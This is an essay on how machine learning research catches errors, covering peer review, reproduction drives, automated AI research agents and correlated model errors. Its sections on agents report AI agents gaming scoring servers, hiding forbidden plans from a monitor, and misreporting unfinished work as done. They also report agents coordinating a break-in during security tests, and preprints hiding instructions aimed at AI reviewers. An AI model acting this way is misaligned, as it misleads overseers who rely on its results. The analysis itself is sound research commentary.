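Two committees can also agree because both overlooked the same error. Measuring how often reviewers miss errors requires papers whose errors are known. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major methodological errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers made little difference.

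A reviewer who finds 2.58 errors out of nine catches about 29% of them. Three such reviewers would together catch 64% on average if they worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot. A real panel will do worse because some errors are harder to spot and reviewers tend to notice the same ones. Biased randomisation was the most frequently detected error in all three papers. These were medical reviewers, so the exact figures may not carry over to machine learning.

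AI-written reviews could increase the overlap. Suppose two of the three reviews come from the same model, which finds as many errors as a person but misses the same ones each time. The panel then amounts to two reviewers, and its chance of catching a given error falls from 64% to 49%. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in full. Such software makes mistakes, and the estimate doesn't show whether those reviews were worse than the rest. Earlier that year, journalists at Nikkei found that some authors had hidden text in their preprints instructing AI reviewers to be positive.

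In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) propose ending peer review before publication. Scientists would post papers online when they thought them ready and revise them in response to comments. Journals would then review these public papers and collect the best. They argue that reviewing takes up a great deal of scientists' time, that it delays results other people could use, and that nobody has produced clear evidence of its benefits. On each question they consider, they think the evidence either favours their proposal or favours neither side, though they admit that on several questions there is very little evidence.

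A published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that the case against review before publication leaves out what it would take to change systems and some of the ways such review may prevent bias.

Machine learning is already close to what Heesen and Bright want. Researchers commonly post a paper online before a conference has decided on it, and others start building on it straight away. Acceptance then works mainly as a prize. This speeds up the field, but any checking has to happen after publication.

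### Rerunning published papers

In the summer of 2026, two projects reran papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the first, by SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions, and completed full reruns of 105. It reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims for only 34 of the 105, and more than 80% for only eight.

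The other claims were not necessarily false. Often the code would not run, files were missing, the instructions were incomplete or the paper relied on outside software that no longer worked. In other cases the experiment ran and gave a different result. Readers can't rely on a result that nobody else can obtain, but a missing file is a much less serious problem than a wrong conclusion.

The second project was a public challenge that the AI company Hugging Face ran for 19 days from 15 July. Participants used their own coding agents to try to reproduce ICML papers and published logs of their attempts, and an automated judge ruled on each claim. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim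 came out false or disputed.

The confirmed errors include a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that used a different formula from the one in the paper. In one paper, meaningless filler text had distorted the scores. Some authors have confirmed the findings and begun corrections. But on 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, and some claims of falsification were wrong. Agents were good at running many checks but worse at noticing when a check rested on a bad assumption, so people still had to read the logs.

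Reading the code without running all of it takes fewer resources. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 random experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had an AI agent compare each paper with its code. Code was available for 87. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, mostly gaps in the code or differences between the paper's description and what the program did. It could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

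That last figure is encouraging for automated checking, but it measures only false alarms. Finding out how many problems the agent missed would take an experiment like Schroter's, with errors planted in advance.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

Rerunning a program can confirm that it produces the published number, but it can't reveal several common errors in machine learning, in which the number is reproducible but doesn't mean what the paper claims.

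The best-known problem is data leakage. Researchers test a model on examples it did not see in training, because it can memorise the ones it saw. Leakage occurs when information from the test, or information that would not be available in real use, is used in training. This makes the test score too high. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly but always gets questions from its training data right. If a fifth of the test questions were in that data, it will score 68% and look better than a model that scores 65% without leakage.

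In a 2023 survey of fields that had adopted machine learning, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found leakage in more than a dozen, affecting hundreds of papers. In one case study, they examined claims that complex models predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they removed the leakage. Language models make leakage harder to avoid because their training data includes much of the public internet, where test questions often end up.

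Test sets can also contain errors. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues checked ten widely used test sets and estimated that an average of about 3% of the labels were wrong. Everyone who used those sets was relying on the same wrong labels, and in some cases correcting them changed which model scored higher.

Other tests are too small. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) finds that many evaluations of reasoning lack transparency, robustness or statistical grounding. A short calculation illustrates the statistical problem. A model with an even chance on each of 30 mathematics questions will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points between runs. Someone who runs it ten times and reports only the best result can expect to report about 64%. To tell a 50% model from a 55% one with 80% power,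 a researcher would need about 1,560 questions for each model. Psychologists had the same problem of low power and selective reporting, but here a repeat run costs very little.

Finally, a paper can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result. Several prominent papers warned that AI models would degrade quickly as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. The results reproduce, but critics pointed out that the experiments had trained each new model only on its predecessor's output. When the critics kept the original data and added each model's output to it, the models got little or no worse.

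### Where to publish a refutation

That dispute is one of many that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) collect in *Position*, which argues that machine learning conferences lack a way to correct their record. Another concerns a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022. Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues replied that its method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that its proof assumed something stronger than the result it set out to prove.

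The largest conferences generally have no editors who can remove a bad paper after acceptance or force its author to withdraw it, and no way to attach a correction. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where the outcome of an argument may depend more on follower counts than on evidence. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten the standard one only because its inventors had set up the standard one badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field would not value one. When critics do publish, few people notice. One formal critique of a well-known 2019 paper had 2% as many citations as the original.

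Delays in correcting errors also do harm. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than a dozen prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Some of the papers were six years old. The team concluded that many of the improvements they reported were not real, and by then other researchers had spent years building on them.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards. Researchers whose paper is criticised could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original. Critics can already submit to the main conference, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers there are often indifferent to the earlier work or sometimes connected with it. They also accept that refutations can be wrong. One team reported that a defence against deliberately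 misleading images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim.

NeurIPS published the proposal, a position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, in 2025, and took a smaller step in a similar direction in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, will be an official track for the first time. The organisers say that reproducibility studies go unrewarded because the field judges papers by novelty, and that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a paper must pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, before the conference will consider it, and it does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The first accepted papers will appear in Sydney in December.

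Hugging Face's challenge changed the incentives more directly. It gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one point for a small-scale reproduction (Hugging Face, 2026). It also offered a prize for the best negative result (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Psychologists who exposed errors before 2011 had no such reward. But the scheme also gives people a reason to declare a claim false too quickly, which may explain some of the mistaken falsifications.

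### Two corrections in alignment research

Alignment researchers have corrected some of their own prominent ideas quite quickly. One was a way to find out what a language model treats as true, which would be valuable if a model ever gave answers it had reason to know were false.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no answer key. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They then trained a probe, a small program that converts this activity into a number *p* between 0 and 1, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

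(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Truth has both properties, so the hope was that the probe would find the direction in the model's activity that represents truth. It did predict the right answers on many questions.

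A year later Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many other things have both properties. Suppose someone adds the word "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the rest. A probe could output 1 for yes and 0 for no on every banana question, and the reverse on every shed question. Both terms are then zero, so the probe gets a perfect score even though it ignores truth. When the team ran such experiments, the method often learned the irrelevant word. In other experiments it learned the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. Rerunning the original experiments would not have revealed this, because the flaw was in what the method rewarded. The team found it by working out what else could satisfy the formula and then building examples to test.

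The second episode concerned sparse autoencoders, programs meant to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. Many groups worked on them in 2023 and 2024. Researchers could score a new version by how accurately it rebuilt the activity and how few features it used, so they always had a measure of progress. But these scores don't show whether the features are useful, much as suppressing an irregular heartbeat turned out not to keep patients alive.

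In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of how useful sparse autoencoders are for detecting users with harmful intentions, including on kinds of prompts absent from the detectors' training data. A simple probe on the model's raw activations did better than detectors built from the autoencoder's features. The team said it would give this line of work lower priority, although it had more at stake than most groups, having released a large public set of sparse autoencoders itself. Other groups kept using sparse autoencoders and related methods, and a negative result on one set of tasks doesn't rule out their value on others.

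Both corrections took between one and three years, which is fast compared with the histories in medicine. Both also concerned questions with a clear test, and the researchers who ran the tests were already prominent. Less famous papers may get less scrutiny. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, zroe1 invites others to help replicate AI safety papers, and participants discuss paying a judge to rule on a disputed paper and publish the reasons. If forum users have to organise this themselves, the field probably has few regular ways of doing it.

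### What a check costs

Correction in machine learning can be fast mainly because checks take little work. The Open Science Collaboration needed several years to repeat 100 psychology studies, while participants in Hugging Face's challenge examined more than twenty times as many papers in under three weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates machine learning's advantage, because the psychologists collected new data, while many of the challenge's checks reused the original code or tested a claim only on a small scale.

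Money explains part of the difference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, or $15,000 in all. 机器之心 reports that SAI's full reruns cost a median of about $8,900 a paper, and that 17 cost more than $100,000. At the median price, full reruns of all 2,226 papers in the challenge would cost about $20 million, and the true total would be higher because a few papers are so expensive. So people will check the cheapest claims many times but perhaps never rerun the largest experiments, including those behind claims about the largest models, which are often the claims that matter for safety.

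Some experiments can't be repeated even with unlimited funding. Only the company that trained a closed model has its weights, so outside researchers can send it questions but can't examine its internal activity the way Farquhar's team did with the models it studied. Companies also retire old versions. SAI found that some ICML papers depended on public models that had since gone offline.

Company researchers can still check such work, but they may not share what they find. The same Chinese article quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that people at leading laboratories hardly read conference papers any more because so many are exaggerated or fake. They can rely on internal results instead, though their employers still use conference papers when hiring. If that is typical, the people best equipped to find errors in the public literature have little reason to correct them, and outsiders cannot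 check the laboratories' internal results.

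## Groups of AI agents doing research

AI agents can rerun other people's machine learning experiments, and groups of them now also do their own research, some of it on alignment problems. Their greatest successes so far came when a computer could score each attempt. The scores showed which methods did not work, but some other mistakes raised the scores. Agents without such a score have judged their own research poorly.

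### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better methods for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and a model about eight times its size learned from those labels. A student that simply copied its teacher would learn the mistakes too, so a good method has to get it to draw on what it already knows. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

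performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy the student would reach with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after learning from correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means the student is right about 65% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means about 79%.

Each agent worked in its own isolated sandbox. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

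The human baseline came from two researchers who only tuned existing methods, so it isn't the best that people could do. Unlimited submissions also let the agents pick whatever did best on the test data. But their best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. Lucky choices on the chat data can't explain those scores. According to Anthropic, the second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on code. It depended on the larger model's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

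One method, which scored 0.93, started with the truth-finding probe that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. Farquhar's team had shown that this probe can pick up irrelevant features instead of truth. The agent gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed, so each could offset the other's mistakes.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, in the system it uses to train its own products. The improvement was half a point, too small to tell apart from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the best and list its score as 0.78. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. This single trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would transfer, but the agents' ideas tended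 to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

### What the score corrected and what it rewarded

The score let agents correct many mistakes quickly. When a method failed, an agent could look at the training records, fix a setting and run it again, or move on. Agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the parts that had no effect, so their methods stopped growing more complex while scores still rose. The shared records also included failures, which psychology journals mostly left out.

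But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and only some of these would fail on fresh test questions.

| What agents did | Why the score rose | Would fresh questions of the same kind expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest model | The test score was partly noise | Yes |
| Changed one prediction at a time and watched the score | Each change revealed a correct label | Yes |
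| Chose the most common answer to each maths problem | It was usually right | No |
| Worked out which AI model had written each piece of code | Some models wrote correct code more often | No |
| Ran the code against tests | The tests gave the answer directly | No |

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The shortcuts also passed the harder maths and coding tests that Wen and colleagues had built to see whether methods carried over, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. People had to inspect the methods directly, and Anthropic disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

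### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which examined ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to improve a small open model on three to five public tests.

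This design closed several loopholes. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about one further test.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so they could not succeed by ignoring a difficult test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

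For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements also held in models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost all of them appeared again in tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison with people is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted each idea once, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. Anthropic highlights that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%. The 85% is an average of the agents' winning methods over several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the proposals by six people. When Anthropic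 compared the best agent method with the best human proposal, the agents' method did 20% better.

The agents' winning score was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had typical measurement errors of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. The hidden test largely avoids this bias because the agents did not use it to choose the leading method.

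The automatic checks missed some side effects. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but the tests were so small that the check only caught drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one drop could be chance, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme, because that figure assumes independent measurements and some runs used the same model. Even so, the pattern suggests that the winning methods made models worse at following instructions, although all ten passed the check.

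A separate monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, agents reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One lucky rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the reported winners came from cheating. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents did not recognise as cheating.

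Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised directly for its results in Petri, which the main study had used as an independent test. The result is promising, but it doesn't rule out that the method was overfitted to the way Petri's auditor tests models.

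### When agents settle on the same idea

In the April experiment, each of the nine agents got a different, vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving training examples different weights. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without directions. These soon concentrated on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They scored almost three times the human baseline, compared with more than four times for the agents with directions.

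The researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured variety by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents each work on a different family, *H* is 3.17 bits. If six work on one family, two on another and one on a third, it is 1.22, and if all nine work on the same family, it is 0. The directions kept *H* from collapsing. Asking Claude to write a long list of specific ideas in advance did not help, because the list also leaned heavily toward self-training.

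*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, shows the same tendency. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 started from a small base model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and trained it into a general assistant. After 104 hours the result was about level with the version the model's own maker had released, scoring 48.2 against 47.9 on tests that the agents did not know existed. But all four agents had chosen the same public collection of worked reasoning examples within the first hour. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, and dropped them. The first choice may have been the best one, or a new idea may not have been able, after a short trial, to match a recipe the agents had spent days improving.

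Adding agents to a group seems to make its ideas only slightly more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares research proposals from groups of three to seven agents on 20 topics. It measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items would be as varied as a given set. Sets of fifty proposals scored 3.09 on average for groups of three and 3.32 for groups of seven, a rise of 7.4%. Larger groups produced more variety on 17 of the 20 topics, so there were still new ideas to find.

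Variety may not always matter. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique, yet scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and performance, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from did not help. When the researchers required two additional agents to propose unusual methods, the test scores were as good or better. In the Petri audits, the unusual method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

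The type of problem may explain the difference. Published research already contained effective treatments for sycophancy, so agents lost little by agreeing on one. The published methods for weak-to-strong supervision were poor, and agents without directions stopped looking for better ones too soon. In Zollman's model, too, transient diversity was most useful when the problem was hard.

### Agents as judges of their own work

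The ByteDance agents often fixed problems with the format, length or difficulty of their training examples, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Other studies have tested more directly how well agents judge research without a score to rely on.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent that could delegate work to other agents. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering.

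The agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It did not recommend acceptance in any of roughly fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. They had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within hours, on the basis of small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. This was another low-power study, but its false conclusion was negative. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

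The AI reviewer might have rejected every paper, so it is uncertain how good it was. Some checking between agents did work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to check the helpers' work, caught all five.

The study is limited because it covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the task required a paper even if the agent had found nothing worth publishing. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems when it worked on one of the questions.

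A larger test found that agents often describe their own work inaccurately. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to list what a good follow-up must include. Nine AI systems each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed a check of whether the paper was honest about the work. The most common problems were papers that did not match their code (90), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68).

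That check was strict, because one failed item was enough to fail the paper. Even if papers had needed to pass only 90% of the items, 104 would still have failed. The newest systems did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine systems passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it could have favoured papers written to its own standards.

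The researchers read the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them off its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that it had finished, but because it based the program on the schedule instead of the plan, the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. The agent continued to trust the program in later reviews, so repeating the check could not reveal the missing experiments.

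Lee and colleagues give the sample as 64 of 105 submissions, although the study has 135. Parts of their analysis also appear to predate the two newest systems. The reported rate of lenient checking may therefore overstate the rate for the best current agents.

An agent can also get a correct result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked agents to distinguish muons from electrons by the time at which their light reached a simulated detector. Agents gave a wrong explanation for a correct result in 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 by two older Gemini models.

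In three of these cases, the agents measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, averaging 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper early flash. Electron events contained about eight times as much light, so a few late arrivals stretched their total duration, and most of the light then fell in the first quarter. Eulig found that 37% of the light arrived in the first nanosecond for muons, against 17% for electrons. At 25 metres the agents' measure no longer separated the particles at all. No score based on the 10-metre data would have revealed the mistake.

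Agents were better at rejecting other people's errors than their own. Eulig gave five agents a false claim about the particles, and all five rejected it after looking at their data. One of them then defended its choice of measurement with claims that its own tables contradicted.

Eulig proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction and testing it under conditions that the agent did not use as evidence. This is close to what Mayo calls a severe test. This test and a second check, which requires knowing a sound measurement in advance, together flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed both after identifying those cases. The study also covers only one simulation, and Eulig alone judged which explanations were wrong.

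### A society of ten thousand agents

If agents are lenient with themselves, other agents could check them. Transformer Lab, a Canadian company, has built a population of AI researchers partly for this purpose. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) argue in *A Society of Researchers* that large groups of agents will organise themselves whether or not anyone plans it. They cite a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests built their own message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face.

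About ten thousand agents have worked in the system so far. A few hundred are principal investigators, who belong to laboratories and keep a memory of their own work. A person called the mayor announces a research topic and a budget. The investigators decide whether to propose a project, and three AI judges score the proposals separately, for method, value and boldness. Each winner directs a group of about a hundred agents.

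Investigators have different roles. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and skeptics propose replications and tests meant to refute earlier claims. Skeptics compete for the same money as everyone else, and they never exchange messages with the people whose work they check. A proposal can win funding whether or not the claim it tests holds up.

The mayor's first topic was how to improve the early training of language models. The laboratories settled on growing a model from a smaller trained one, and one of them measured a small gain. It asked in its paper whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another laboratory found that different ways of counting gave opposite answers. A third, which had no stake in the earlier numbers, rebuilt the whole process and reported that the grown model reached the same quality with about 30% less computing,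 even counting the small model's training.

That laboratory trained each kind of model three times, and the gap between the two kinds was nearly a hundred times the variation among the runs without growth. But any flaw in the laboratory's data or accounting would affect all of those runs. Several laboratories that had never communicated tested the same claim and did not all agree. The mayor has now opened a new call to settle the question.

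The disagreement is encouraging, because agents that copied one another would probably have hidden it. But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with an unorganised group given the same computing budget, so nobody knows whether the institutions made the difference. They credit the rebuild to a laboratory without a stake in the result, but do not say whether skeptics did it. No outside reviewers have examined the papers.

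Separate laboratories were not always independent either. In one funded project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. Treating the two laboratories' reports as independent evidence would have meant counting one experiment twice.

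## How many independent researchers a thousand copies make

Two separate experiments can provide little more evidence than one if the agents who ran them made the same mistake. A theorem about juries and a formula from survey statistics give a rough estimate of how much agreement among many copies of a model adds to a single copy's answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave the classic reason to trust a group over its members. Suppose an odd number of jurors, *n*, vote on a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each juror is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than one half, and one juror's being right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

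P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from *n*. This probability rises with *n* and approaches 1. If three jurors are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such jurors is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

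The theorem assumes that jurors err independently. A thousand jurors who always vote alike are right exactly as often as one of them. Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992, and *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) credits his later work for showing that majority voting becomes less effective as the correlation rises. Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation makes a jury of equally able members less reliable, and that adding members to such a jury can make it even less reliable until it reaches a certain size.

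Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified premises. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. They also argue that competence and independence are in tension. One reason is that people become competent by studying the same good evidence and methods, and they pick up the same mistakes. The same could happen to AI models as they improve.

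### The effective number of researchers

Suppose *n* researchers each estimate the same quantity, such as how often a safety test misses bad behaviour. Each estimate contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two researchers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from each researcher's own variance, and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) ways of pairing a researcher with another. If *m* researchers had independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent researchers that the group is worth:

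*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, where members of the same cluster tend to give similar answers. For a thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3.

| Researchers | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
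| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent researchers cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. Each error has a part that all the copies share and a part unique to each copy. If ρ is 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance. Averaging a thousand copies reduces the variance of the unique part to almost nothing (0.7 ÷ 1,000) but leaves the shared part unchanged.

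The formula applies to researchers who answer the same question. A thousand agents who run a thousand different experiments still do a thousand experiments' worth of work. Random noise in their measurements still averages out, but shared errors don't, such as those from a flawed test that every agent trusts.

### A shared blind spot

A single correlation figure may not show how errors are spread over the questions. Suppose every copy of a model is wrong on the same 10% of questions because of a gap in its training. On the other 90%, each copy is right 80% of the time, and the copies' errors are independent. Each copy is then right on 72% of all questions.

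| Copies voting | Majority right, if all errors are independent | Majority right, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 11 | 94% | 89% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The majority's accuracy never exceeds 90%, however many copies vote. The correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.29, nearly the same as in the calculation that gave 3.3 effective researchers, but here the copies do very well on most questions and fail completely on the rest. A test with only three copies would not have revealed the problem, because the two columns are still equal at that size.

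*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also distinguishes panels of AI judges that tend to fail together on all kinds of questions from panels that fail together on one vulnerable group of questions. An overseer who knows only the average correlation can't tell which kind of panel they have.

Real models do share blind spots. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. That is a little over 1% of the questions, and some of the 160 could be mistakes in the answer key. The models did not always give the same wrong answer, so a careful reader could sometimes have noticed a problem from their disagreement.

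### How correlated the errors of different models are

Copies of one model share their weights, so we would expect them to share errors. Researchers have mostly measured how correlated errors are across different models, where a correlation is less obvious.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were of similar size. More accurate models also shared more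 errors, even after the analysis controlled for those similarities.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that chance would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time and have independent errors will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so they score 0.5. The researchers' own measure also counts which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. The scores rose as models became more capable, as Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument would suggest.

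Goel and colleagues then studied how this similarity affects supervision by having nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the mistake as correct. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

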